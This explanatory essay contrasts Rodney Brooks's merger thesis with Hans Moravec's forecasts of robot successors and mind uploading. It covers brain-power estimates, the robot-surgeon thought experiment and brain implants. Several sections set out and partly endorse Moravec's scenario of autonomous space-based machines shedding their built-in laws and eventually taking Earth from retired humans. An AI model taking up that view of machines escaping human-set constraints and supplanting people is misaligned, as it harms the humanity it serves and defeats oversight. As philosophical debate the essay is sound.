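# Rodney Brooks's "Flesh and Machines" against Hans Moravec on robot successors and mind uploading

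## The two roboticists and Moravec's forecast of robot successors

The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec disagree about what will happen to humanity as machines grow more capable. Moravec expects intelligent robots to replace humans as the beings that shape the future (succession), and he expects some people to move their minds from the brain to a computer (mind uploading). In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks rejected both forecasts and predicted a merger. He expected people to gradually become part machine through implants and other changes to the body, so there would be no separate humanity for robots to replace.

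Brooks and Moravec both explain people without appealing to a soul or a vital force. Brooks describes everyone he meets, including his own children, as a machine, "a big bag of skin full of biomolecules". Moravec thinks that physical law accounts for the whole brain and that a computer can simulate physical law. They disagree about what engineers can build, in what order and how soon.

Brooks and Moravec met at Stanford, where Brooks arrived as a graduate student. The inventor Ray Kurzweil mentions in Wired's *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002) that Moravec was then living in his laboratory. The journalist John Markoff writes that he was camping in the attic, in a passage that Afflictor reprinted as *Brooks Puzzled About How He Might Create His Own AI*. Moravec was born in Austria and raised in Montreal, and had built his first robot at age ten. At Stanford he was working on a wheeled cart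 that photographed its surroundings, located obstacles, planned a path, rolled about a meter and began again. He told Charles Platt, who profiled him in *Superhumanism* (1995), that by 1979 the cart reached its destination three times out of four and needed five hours to travel 90 feet. Moravec moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, ran its Mobile Robot Laboratory, and set out his forecasts in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

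Brooks grew up in South Australia and at twelve built a machine that played tic-tac-toe without a mistake, according to Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002). As a young professor at MIT, he too built robots that calculated before they moved. He changed his mind in December 1984 while watching insects during a stay with his in-laws in Thailand, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019). He reasoned that creatures with perhaps 100,000 neurons could not be doing the mathematics he demanded of his robots, yet they hunted, fed and dodged his hand. So he began to build machines from simple reflexes stacked in layers. His robot Allen could weave through a crowded room using one rule for avoiding objects and another for wandering. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, scurried over uneven ground. In 1990, Brooks and two of his students founded the company iRobot, which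 released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. He also directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the larger laboratory that followed it from 1997 to 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*.

Brooks and Moravec both build robots from the bottom up and take animals as their guide. They disagree about how much of the progress from insect-like to human-like robots will come from faster computers.

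### The brain-power estimate

Moravec's forecast grew out of an embarrassing gap between how well computers could reason and how poorly robots could see and move. By the 1960s, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers, the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, explained the gap by evolution. Our ancestors competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and became superb at both, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old and we do it badly. A computer therefore needs little power to match our reasoning, but far more than any robot then had to match the rest of the brain. Moravec concluded that intelligent machines would arrive about as fast as researchers could afford the hardware.

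To measure the shortfall, Moravec needed to know how much computing matches a given amount of nerve tissue, and he used the retina to estimate it. Besides its light-sensitive cells, the retina contains circuitry that detects edges and motion, a job that robot-vision programs also do. In the third chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) calculates that the retina makes a million detections per image at ten images a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, his standard unit).

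In the 1994 talk he scaled this up to the whole brain, which he estimated was equivalent to ten thousand supercomputers or a million personal computers. A supercomputer of the time did about 10⁹ computations per second, which puts the brain at about 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ and a personal computer at a millionth of that, 10⁷. He noted that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so this is one doubling every two years. A million is about 2²⁰, so personal computers needed twenty doublings to match the brain, which would take forty years, until about 2034.

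Six years earlier, in *Mind Children*, he had used the same requirement of ten trillion operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to meet it before 2010 and a personal computer to do so around 2030. By 2008 he had raised the requirement tenfold. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* he compared the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina with the brain's 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000. He multiplied his estimate for the retina by that ratio and rounded up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that the requirement rose because he had switched from scaling by the number of neurons to scaling by volume, since neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His forecast date hardly changed because computing had meanwhile begun to get cheaper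 faster.

The multiplier is uncertain, and Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). By the round figures in *Robot*, the brain has a thousand times as many neurons as the retina but a hundred thousand times its volume, so the estimate is 10¹² if scaled by neuron count and 10¹⁴ if scaled by volume. If computing power keeps doubling every two years, a hundredfold error shifts the forecast date by only about thirteen years.

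Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is a target for a machine that performs as well as a brain, and a faithful copy of somebody's brain could need much more. Spread over 100 billion neurons, that is 1,000 instructions per second for each, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons.

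### Four generations of universal robots

Robots would not need the full amount to be useful. Moravec expected them to develop through the universal robot, a mass-produced machine that runs programs for physical tasks as a personal computer runs them for data. He predicted four generations, each taking a decade. The table gives the dates and power ratings from the 1994 talk, along with his revised ratings from 2008.

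| Dates | MIPS (1994) | MIPS (2008) | Animal scale | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 20,000 | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mammal | Learning by reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| 2030–2040 | 30 million | 100 million | Human | Reasoning |

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) illustrates the steps with a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A reptile-scale robot follows its program rigidly. If it bangs its elbow while chopping, it keeps doing so until its owner moves it or the software company sends a fix. A mammal-scale robot has several ways to do each step, each with a weight. Separate programs lower the weight after a collision and raise it after a success, so after enough collisions the robot switches to chopping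 with its other hand. A primate-scale robot first cooks the dish many times in an internal model of the kitchen and adjusts the weights there, so it cooks the dish properly on its first real attempt. If the model also included people, the robot could learn a task by watching someone do it.

The human-scale robot combines such a simulator with a reasoning program. When told that water is running in the bathtub, it works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. It can also take very general orders. Moravec's examples include "earn a living" and "make a smarter robot". Once robots can carry out the second order, they design their own successors.

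The stages are evenly spaced because Moravec matches each animal's brain size to steadily rising computer power. Evolution was less regular. By Moravec's count, our ancestors took 300 million years to get from something insect-like to something lizard-like, and only 50 million to get from monkey to human. In his preface to *Robot* (1998), Moravec concedes that his schedule is probably too optimistic for the early decades and too conservative for the later ones.

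### Retirement, built-in law and the Exes

The next part of Moravec's forecast concerns economics and politics, and no curve supports it. In the 1994 talk he reasons that when robots take over farming and manufacturing, people will live by serving and amusing one another. But robots don't buy amusements, so money would pile up in the robot industries, and in the extreme case warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could pay for. His remedy is social security. The state would tax the robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age until it approached birth. He describes the result as "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

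In Moravec's forecast, companies would run without people by about 2050, and the pensioners' main political task would be to keep those companies paying taxes. Only humans would vote, so they would set the tax rates. Each robot company would have a very powerful planning system, with simple conditioning modules that decide which outcomes it finds desirable. Moravec would write the law into those modules, perhaps the entire body of corporate law with human rights and antitrust provisions, so that the company would have no wish to cheat. Further clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue, by force if necessary. He has few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, because engineers can build robots that enjoy it.

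Moravec would permit unlimited growth only away from Earth. Companies would move much of their research into space anyway, to escape high taxes on large and dangerous plants, and any human who wanted to exceed the legal limits on enhancement would also have to leave. Some of those companies would then fail, and their divisions in space would carry on with no owner. Moravec calls such a division an Ex, and he uses the same word for a former human who has left. Exes redesign themselves as they please, and with no voters to direct these changes, the divisions gradually lose their old built-in laws. Exes trade inventions and whole personalities, merge, divide and pick up parasites, and an Ex that falls behind will probably end up as raw material for its neighbors. Moravec thinks this could be the routine fate of humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" before leaving.

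Moravec did not expect the retired humans to keep Earth forever. He thought the machines in space would eventually take it for their own purposes, and he told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long after that. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

### Why he welcomes it

Moravec's main reason is an argument about inheritance. He wrote in *The Universal Robot* that humans pass on both DNA and a culture of examples, language, books and, lately, machines. The culture already contains far more information than the DNA and changes much faster. Once robots are fully intelligent, culture can live without biology. Because these robots would grow up among us and learn our skills and values, he considers them the children of our minds, and parents do not usually mourn being outdone by their children. Humanity will have produced "a worthy successor", as he put it in both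 1991 and 1994, though he allows that one could just as well say humanity had transformed itself. He was blunter in 2000, when he wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that we should give these descendants every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Moravec also has more practical reasons. He thinks some disaster, perhaps a comet or a change in the sun, will eventually overwhelm a species tied to one planet and one kind of body. He also doubts that anyone could stop the process, since every step toward intelligent robots rewards the people who make and buy them. He told Platt that people like himself are "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

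The comparison with children works only if the machines keep something of human values, and Moravec mostly hopes that they will. When Platt objected that his system of built-in laws looked unstable, Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how well people crafted it. Out in space, where the laws lapse, he expects former humans to stay decent, asking why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. He also expects long-lived beings with vast memories to guard their reputations. Concern for reputation protects those with whom others want to trade, but retired humans would have little that an Ex needs, so it is not obvious that an Ex would lose any partners by mistreating them. Moravec does suggest that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defense, and he thinks our successors will take a historian's interest in us. He rated his projection as a whole at least 50 percent probable.

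### What extrapolation from hardware can show

A trend in computing prices supports only a rough forecast of when a given amount of calculation will be cheap. Moravec also needs robots to become more capable as computing power grows, and he has some evidence that they do. By his account, falling prices between 1960 and 1990 gave artificial intelligence researchers more computers but hardly any faster ones, and their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. Power per machine then rose through 10 and 100 MIPS to 1,000, and robots started doing things they had failed at for decades. The cart's five-hour crawl in 1979 ran on 1 MIPS. In 2000 a program with 1,000 MIPS built dense three-dimensional maps of a room, processing more than one camera view per second.

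In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned the link. If the computer on the typical researcher's desk sets the pace, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? Moravec maintained that intelligence takes terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. This is a real concession, because knowledge and programs have no price curve to extrapolate. He expected to gain them in small steps, as evolution did, without a great theory.

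Moravec's earlier dates show another gap in the method. In 1978 he thought a crash program might reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years. In both 1988 and 1998 he said it would take forty. He had worked out what a powerful enough machine would cost, but nobody bought one, so much of the slippage had nothing to do with the cost of circuits.

According to Kurzweil's review in Wired, Brooks agreed that computers would match the brain's computational power within a couple of decades. In *Flesh and Machines* he asks why robots and simulated organisms still fall so far short of living things, and considers four answers: a few badly chosen parameters, environments that are too simple, too little computer power, or something missing from our models of biology. He grants that more computer power has sometimes been enough by itself. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess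 champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched moves in essentially the same way as a program of the mid-1960s, but it examined 200 million positions a second instead of a few hundred. Kasparov thought it played as though it had a plan.

Even so, Brooks was "still doubtful that more computer power, by itself, will be sufficient". He argued that power had doubled every eighteen months to two years since both fields began, so it was getting hard to blame a shortage of it. Moravec's history is a good reply for robotics before 1990, because the machines were stuck at 1 MIPS and the robots did not benefit from those doublings. It is a weaker reply to Brooks's example from artificial life. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray released self-copying programs into a simulated computer, and they soon evolved parasites. Years of further work, some of it on thousands of networked computers, produced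 little that was more interesting.

Brooks suspected that there was a missing ingredient, an undiscovered mathematical principle of living systems that he nicknamed "the juice", but he admitted that he had no data for it. He thought the field probably needed "a few Einsteins or Edisons". Moravec had heard a similar claim from his Stanford adviser, John McCarthy, who used to joke that artificial intelligence was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec had developed his hardware argument in opposition to McCarthy. In Scientific American he said the argument would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some specific animal or human skill after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. As of 2008, he saw "no evidence yet for such a missing principle".

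## The argument over moving a mind into a machine

In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec complains that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". He considers two biological ways of keeping up with the machines and rejects both. Genetic engineers would still have to build people out of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and out of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. A brain transplanted into a robot body would keep its limited intelligence. He therefore looks for a way to move the mind out of the brain.

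### The robot surgeon

Moravec described the operation in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) and revised it for *Mind Children*. The patient is awake, with only the skull anesthetized. Beside the operating table stands a computer that could match a human brain but has no program to run. In the 1986 version a robot surgeon copies the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons. In the later version it works down through the brain in layers:

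1. The surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. They chart the chemistry of the top few millimeters in three dimensions and pick up the pulses passing among the neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and gives it the same inputs as the living tissue. Patient and surgeon compare the two sets of outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.
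3. The patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the neurons nearby and send out the program's signals in place of the tissue's. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should notice no difference.
4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the bypassed cells and sucks them out. The hand then sinks a fraction of a millimeter and starts on the next layer.

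Eventually the skull is empty and the surgeon's hand rests in the brainstem. The patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought. When the surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient's eyes open in a new body, in the style, color and material the patient chose. The patient can now think a thousand times faster, store backups on tape and travel between planets as a laser signal. Moravec considered this a real and highly desirable possibility, though he allowed readers to treat it as a thought experiment.

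The story conflates the question of whether the copy would work as a mind with the question of whether it would be the same person as the patient. Somebody could accept that the computer thinks, remembers and feels, and still believe that the patient died during the operation.

For the copy to work, the instruments must record everything about the tissue that affects its behavior. The computer must also keep pace with the living brain, which may take far more computing power than Moravec's estimate for a machine that merely performs as well as one. And consciousness must depend on what brain tissue does, whatever the material. The patient can use the button to test the recording and the speed, but not the assumption about consciousness. If the program sends the right signals, the rest of the brain, including the parts that control speech, receives exactly what it would have received from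 the tissue. The patient would therefore report no difference even if some experience had gone missing.

### Pattern identity and body identity

Moravec knew that some people would accept that the copy works but still say the operation had killed the original person. He called their position body identity, the view that a person is the stuff their body is made of. His own view, pattern identity, is that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". He considered the rest "mere jelly" and held that the person survives if the process continues.

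The slow surgery makes pattern identity easier to accept because the patient never seems to die. But the theory doesn't require slowness, and Moravec thought a single quick scan would work just as well. To defend this, he borrowed the matter transmitter from science fiction. The machine scans a traveler, knocks out the atoms one at a time, and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. If the receiver is off, the traveler is plainly dead. A believer in body identity concludes that the traveler dies either way and that a working receiver only adds an impostor, while Moravec thinks the traveler goes along the beam and arrives.

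If there are two receivers, two people step out, and both remember stepping in. Moravec says both are the traveler. He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which is still one message however many books it appears in. But a person is also a process, so the duplicates start to differ as soon as they start living. If someone kills one of them at the instant of arrival, Moravec thinks no person has been lost, but if the killer waits a year, it is murder. He admits that it is about as hard to say when one person becomes two as when a fetus becomes a person.

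This is consistent, but it changes what survival means. A patient about to be shot would probably be terrified even after hearing that the hospital had made a perfect backup that morning. Moravec regards this fear as an "evolutionary hangover" from the days when everyone existed in one copy. That would explain why people feel the fear even if it is mistaken, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

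One of Moravec's alternatives to surgery fits his own theory badly. A computer worn like eyeglasses would watch its owner for years, learn to imitate them well enough to fool friends on the phone, and take over their life in a mechanical body when they died. Moravec says the process in the owner's head must continue, but a program could imitate the owner's behavior without reproducing that process.

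Moravec also drew some strange conclusions from pattern identity. If only the pattern matters, a program that reaches the same results by a different route is still the same person. A person described in full in a book might live whenever a superintelligent reader worked out what they would do next. Moravec even wondered whether the reader was necessary, but chose not to pursue the idea. He conceded that his position has "clear dualistic implications", because it gives the mind an identity apart from its machinery. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to carry people beyond human limits), treats this as a fatal flaw. According to The New Atlantis, he argues that uploading would not preserve personal identity, and that people who hope it will are treating the mind dualistically while calling themselves materialists.

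The charge of dualism is too strong, since a program can run on many computers without having a soul. The worry about identity is harder to dismiss, because the patient, unlike a reader with two printings of the same novel, cares very much which body wakes up.

Even under pattern identity, Moravec does not expect an uploaded person to remain the same person forever. He expects uploaded minds to trade memories and skills until each remembers mostly other people's experiences, and he expects competition to change any immortal mind beyond recognition. He therefore thinks that in the very long run it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with uploaded humans.

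### What Brooks accepts

Brooks can't object to mind uploading, which he called downloading, on the grounds that minds need living tissue. In chapter 8 of *Flesh and Machines*, he argues that people are machines and have emotions, so being a machine doesn't rule out having emotions. He then imagines building an exact duplicate of a person from the same kinds of matter. The duplicate would surely be conscious, and a slightly altered one would still count as human, because every newborn differs from everyone before it. After enough small alterations, the builder might have something made of silicon and steel that still functions as a human does. Brooks concludes that such a machine could in principle have "both genuine emotions and consciousness".

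Like Moravec, Brooks gets from flesh to hardware by small steps, and something essential could be lost in the process. But Brooks claims less. He leaves open whether people are more than conventional computers, whereas Moravec's story of the surgeon works only if a computer program is enough to produce a mind. The philosopher John Searle had denied that a program could be enough. He imagined himself in a locked room, answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, and pointed out that he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Brooks replies that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. He thinks the whole room could in principle be conscious, though it might need some mechanism beyond the rules. None of this settles whether a copy would be the same person as the patient, since an engineer could build a conscious machine without copying anybody.

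The technology critic Stephen Talbott rejects the premise, shared by Brooks and Moravec, that people are machines. In *The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks* (2003), he complains that Brooks keeps asserting this without showing it. Talbott argues that if explanation has to start from the smallest parts, it starts with quantum physics, where nobody finds anything like a machine. If Brooks starts with biomolecules instead, Talbott says, he needs a reason for stopping there, because the question of how an organism keeps its order and form comes up again inside the cell.

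Brooks answers the quantum point by defining a machine as just a collection of components that interact according to physical rules, as quantum systems do too. But a hurricane is a machine by that definition, so calling people machines explains little about minds. It also doesn't establish his further claim that people differ from his robot Genghis in quantity and not in quality.

### Hormones and the body

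Brooks aimed his two most concrete objections at Kurzweil, who hopes to obtain the software of intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil quotes both in his Wired review. The first is that Kurzweil "neglects the primary role played by the bath of neurotransmitters and hormones". This objection also applies to Moravec's surgeon, who charts the chemistry of each layer but uses electrodes that deliver only electrical and magnetic signals. As the surgeon removed more tissue, the remaining brain would lose whatever chemicals that tissue used to release.

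Kurzweil replies that these chemicals carry little information and are easier to model than neurons. He has a point about the signal, since a hormone level is a single, slowly changing quantity that reaches many cells. But neurons vary in how they respond to it, and a good model of a neuron has to include its response. This makes a mind harder to copy, though not impossible.

Brooks's own laboratory had built a crude version of this in Kismet, an expressive robot with a variable for loneliness. When loneliness rises, the vision system gives skin-colored things priority over toys, and small annoyances are more likely to make the robot display fear or anger. A single slowly changing variable alters many other parts of the system, roughly as a hormone does. This doesn't show that Kismet feels lonely. When Brooks's company gave a doll called My Real Baby a similar emotional system, everyone involved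 considered the emotions fake.

Brooks's second objection is that Kurzweil neglects the body's role "in placing constraints and providing noncomputational aspects to our existence". Kurzweil answers that a roboticist should know that engineers can build bodies, and that a simulated body in a simulated world might also work. Moravec had already described both options. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he imagines an aging person who relies more and more on remote robots and virtual reality, and ends up as a brain in a vat wired to rented bodies. Electronics then replace the brain bit by bit as it fails.

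The uploaded patient would have a body, but a different one. The surgeon tests every layer of the simulation while the old body is still attached, then swaps the body in the final step, which the patient has no button to test. Moravec also defined the person as the process in "my head and body", and the operation discards everything below the brainstem. Although he could reply that people survive amputations and transplants, no surgeon has ever replaced the whole body at once.

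The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles goes further than Brooks. *Self and Skin* reports that the robot surgeon first prompted her project, and quotes her calling it "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she traces Moravec's idea to the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, who defined information as distinct from the material that carries it. She argues that it was then a small step to imagine information flowing from one material to another without loss. She holds that the particular character of thought depends on the body that does the thinking.

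Hayles is right that Moravec assumes the separation and doesn't demonstrate it. The reader has to accept that a layer of brain is equivalent to its signals before the patient presses the button. But if thought gets its character from the body, it follows only that an uploaded person would think differently, which Moravec expected. He even imagined a last stage with no body at all, which Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, identifies as his ideal of a "truly bodiless mind". Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes him admitting that the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

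Brooks agrees with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that the way people operate in the world is tied to having a body, but he thinks Dreyfus was wrong to conclude that machines could never do the same.

### The juice

In chapter 8, Brooks discusses "the juice," a principle he suspects we are missing. He doesn't apply it to uploading there, but it bears on whether a copy of a mind would work. He explains it with the example of a programmer who simulates elastic objects but leaves out their mass. The objects fall correctly because gravity accelerates everything equally, which encourages the programmer. But when the objects collide, the simulation goes wrong, and no amount of tuning or computing power can fix it.

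The surgeon could make the same kind of mistake, because a short test under narrow conditions can't rule out later errors. A program might match the tissue perfectly for an hour in an operating room and fail months later, when the patient tries to learn a language.

Still, the juice is a bigger problem for someone designing a mind than for someone copying one. Brooks says it requires no new physics. If that is right, a simulation that reproduced the physics of a brain in enough detail would also reproduce the juice, even if nobody had discovered what it was. The difficulty is the amount of computation. Brooks points out that matter constantly does things that would be "incredibly expensive to compute", such as folding large molecules into shape. Without knowing the missing principle, someone copying a brain couldn't tell which of these details were safe to leave out.

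Kurzweil replies that science already knows some of the principles, including self-organization and massive parallelism, and will learn the rest by reverse-engineering the brain. One of Brooks's own analogies partly supports Kurzweil. Brooks imagines giving a working computer to scientists who have electricity but no concept of computation. He suspects they would have to invent the concept before they could understand the machine, perhaps with the help of measurements on its wires. That is a kind of reverse-engineering, though nobody can say how long it would take.

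Brooks criticizes the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher David Chalmers for proposing a missing ingredient without data, then admits that he is doing the same. Penrose attributes consciousness to quantum effects inside cells, and Chalmers suggests that it may rest on an unknown basic property of the universe. Brooks's proposal is more modest than either, but it is also a guess for now.

### Forecast dates and motives

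When Salon asked Brooks in 2002 about downloading minds, he said he didn't know whether it would ever be possible. He said an individual's consciousness might be so tied to that person's brain and development that nobody could download it for "the next three or four hundred years". He gave no calculation for the figure and called the matter unknowable. But his reason applies only to copying an existing mind, since engineers might learn how to build minds in general and still be unable to read a particular one.

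Brooks also wonders whether people are clever enough to move a mind into a machine. His MIT colleague Patrick Winston used to tell students about a pet raccoon that was dexterous, but that nobody expected to build a robot raccoon. Brooks speculates that no form of life can understand itself well enough to engineer its own equal. Moravec gives the difficult work to a robot surgeon, so human surgeons wouldn't need to be that clever. But if Brooks's speculation were true, people could never build a robot as intelligent as themselves, and the robot surgeon would have to come about some other way.

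Brooks was also suspicious of the forecasters' motives. In a passage from the book that Futility Closet reprinted as *Lifeboats for All*, he recalls a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, his former postdoctoral student, titled "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Maes had collected as many public predictions of downloading as she could find and plotted the predicted dates against the years the forecasters would turn seventy. Brooks reports that the years matched for every forecaster.

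Moravec was born in 1948 and turned seventy in 2018, between the dates he gave in *Mind Children* for a brain-equivalent supercomputer (before 2010) and personal computer (around 2030). He was also open about his hopes, and wrote that some people expected life-extending methods "within our lifetimes". Kurzweil, born in the same year, fits the pattern less well. According to The New Atlantis, he predicted in 1999 that people would merge with technology so thoroughly that hardly any ordinary humans would remain by 2100. But that date is for nearly everybody, and the first uploads could come much earlier.

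Maes's observation is a reason to check the forecasters' assumptions carefully, especially where they had to choose a number. It can't show that uploading is impossible or far off, because people sometimes hope for things that do happen. Brooks also appeals to motives elsewhere, accusing critics of artificial intelligence, including Chalmers, of clinging to human specialness. Talbott objects that Brooks does this instead of answering their arguments. The accusation looks doubtful in Chalmers's case, since Chalmers (2014) wrote in *Mind Uploading* that to match the speed and capacity of machines, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely".

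## Brooks's argument that people will merge with machines

Reporters kept asking Brooks whether intelligent robots would one day decide that people were useless and take over the world. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) replied that this would not happen, because no "us" would be left for "pure robots" to replace. By the time robots were clever enough to try, he argued, people would have put so much of the same technology into their own bodies that nobody would be purely human. He repeated the argument in *Flesh and Machines* in 2002 and again in 2008.

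### From repair to enhancement

Brooks starts with devices that already worked. By 2000, thousands of deaf people could hear again with cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals and stimulate nerve cells in the inner ear. Researchers had begun to test retina chips that gave some blind people simple perceptions. One of Brooks's colleagues, who had lost both legs, was a prototype robot from the knees down, with metal shafts, fluid-filled joints, circuit boards, batteries and loose wiring.

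The book devotes a chapter to such devices. In his Times Higher Education review, *Now monkeys control robots* (2002), Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, complained that Brooks hardly looked beyond MIT. Brooks mentioned only in passing the work at Emory University in which signals from human brains moved a computer mouse. The omission weakens the book as a survey, though the missing work would have supported Brooks's argument.

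Brooks expects the technology to spread from patients to healthy people. In *How will computation and communication change our everyday lives, again?* (2002), he predicts that the need to treat disabled people will drive the difficult research and that "plastic surgery" uses will follow. The first might be a way of typing by thought, and later the network would send data into the brain. In MIT Technology Review's *Toward a Brain-Internet Link* (2003), he suggested that by 2020 ordinary people might feel as comfortable with a wireless Internet implant as they did with laser eye surgery at the mall. He thought aging baby boomers would demand repairs to their nervous systems, and the American military was already paying for research on brain-machine interfaces. He had the idea for the implant while brushing his teeth and trying to remember who sang "La Bamba", a scenario in which an implant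 would have given him the name Ritchie Valens.

Brooks expects competition to spread the implants further. Schools would at first have to stop children from switching them on during the SAT, the American college entrance test, but soon a child might need one to have any chance in a new Internet version of the test. He told Salon he warns his own children that although they may rebel with a tongue stud, their kids will get wireless implants and message friends while seeming to listen to their parents. He hadn't changed his mind by the end of the decade. In *The Robot Invasion Is Coming*, Brooks (2010) predicted an "Augmented Olympics" and arguments over the definition of a human.

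Others doubted that healthy people would volunteer for brain implants. Dertouzos (1999), in *Brain Implants*, granted that people undergo plastic surgery for silly reasons, but thought they would think twice before tampering with their brains. A researcher interviewed in Discover's *The Brain* (2005) said that uninjured soldiers were "probably not going to want electrodes put into their heads".

They had a point, because laser eye surgery is a poor comparison. It corrects a defect and doesn't require opening the skull. An implant may give a deaf person a new sense, but a healthy person who has forgotten a singer's name can look it up on a phone. The story about the school test is more persuasive, since people do accept costs and risks when their rivals accept them. But that pressure starts only when an implant is significantly better than a phone, and no consumer implant of the kind Brooks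 described had appeared by the end of 2020.

### Robots built one after another

Brooks also told Salon that nobody would build a super-intelligent robot from scratch. He expected engineers to build one robot after another over the next 20 to 40 years, while people decided which traits they liked. If they didn't like "uppity robots", they would put controls in. He thought a fiendish genius building a monster in secret was about as likely as somebody building a 747 in his backyard.

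Gradual development gives people many chances to correct mistakes, as long as a bad trait shows up while they can still do without the robots that have it. But Brooks and Moravec both expect gradual development. Moravec's universal robots improve generation by generation, with satisfied customers at every stage, and they still end up as humanity's successors.

Brooks thought designers would leave in some troublesome features. In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, Brooks (2000) expects people to want household and factory robots that raise no more ethical issues than a refrigerator. He also expects a second kind of robot, with which people will increasingly empathize, and which may one day ask to be treated as people treat one another. In *Flesh and Machines* he warns that robots with emotions "will be a problem" for their owners' consciences.

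### Whether people can stay a step ahead

The claim that there will be no "us" isn't enough to support the argument, because robots could still push aside a person with a cochlear implant, or even one with ten implants. Merged people would be safe only if they were also at least as capable as the robots. Brooks predicted in 2000 that the "robot-people" would stay "a step ahead" of the pure robots.

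Brooks gave his reason most fully in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (Brooks, 2008), an essay IEEE Spectrum published in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and others. He argued that powerful artificial intelligence is already evolving alongside people and won't spring from a sudden "big bang". He says a merger is more likely to come before any stand-alone superhuman intelligence, and that people will stay ahead because they will adopt their machines' technologies "right into our own heads and bodies".

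Brooks's argument works only if whatever makes a machine capable can also be put into a person soon after the machine has it, and if the brain doesn't limit what the combined person and machine can do.

If machine ability doubles every year and each improvement reaches people as an implant three years later, people always have an eighth of the machines' ability, because the machines double three times during the lag. The fraction stays the same, but the gap grows about a thousandfold every ten years. If implants lag by L years and machine ability doubles every D years, people have 2^(−L/D) of what machines have. With a doubling every two years, the rate Brooks cites for computer speed, a three-year lag leaves people with about 35 percent. They draw level only if the lag is zero, which is hard to imagine because an implant has to get through safety trials and surgery, while a robot can have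 the new part as soon as it works.

The calculation leaves out what people's own brains contribute, which could keep them ahead for a time. Suppose a brain is worth 100 units of ability, machines start at 1 unit and double yearly, and the abilities of brain and implant add together. The person with the three-year-old implant then leads until the machines reach about 114 units, which takes just under seven years. After that, the brain's fixed contribution matters less and less, and the person's total ability falls toward an eighth of the machines'. Brooks makes a similar point in *Flesh and Machines* about an abacus user who once beat an electronic calculator. He calls a human advantage in pure speed "a losing proposition" because computers eventually pass any fixed speed.

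Simply adding the implant's abilities to the brain's may also overstate what the person can do, since the two may have to take turns. If a ten-hour job includes one hour of judgment that only the person's brain can do, then even an implant that did the rest instantly would make the person at most ten times faster. A stand-alone AI that makes its own judgments does not have this limit.

Much of the delay may come from the difficulty of connecting brains to computers. *Brain Computer Symbiosis* describes how computers have taken over many clerical tasks, so that communication between brain and computer becomes the next bottleneck. A good implant could ease that bottleneck, which is probably the best reason for a healthy person to want one. In 2002, though, Brooks saw "considerable challenges" in understanding how neurons encode information. The neuroscientist Richard Andersen told Scientific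 American that "very little" was known about the circuits for higher cognition. In the Spectrum report, Horgan described electrodes inserted through holes drilled in the skull, with a risk of infection and brain damage. He also cited Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to control robotic arms through chips in their brains and said no one had any idea how memories are encoded.

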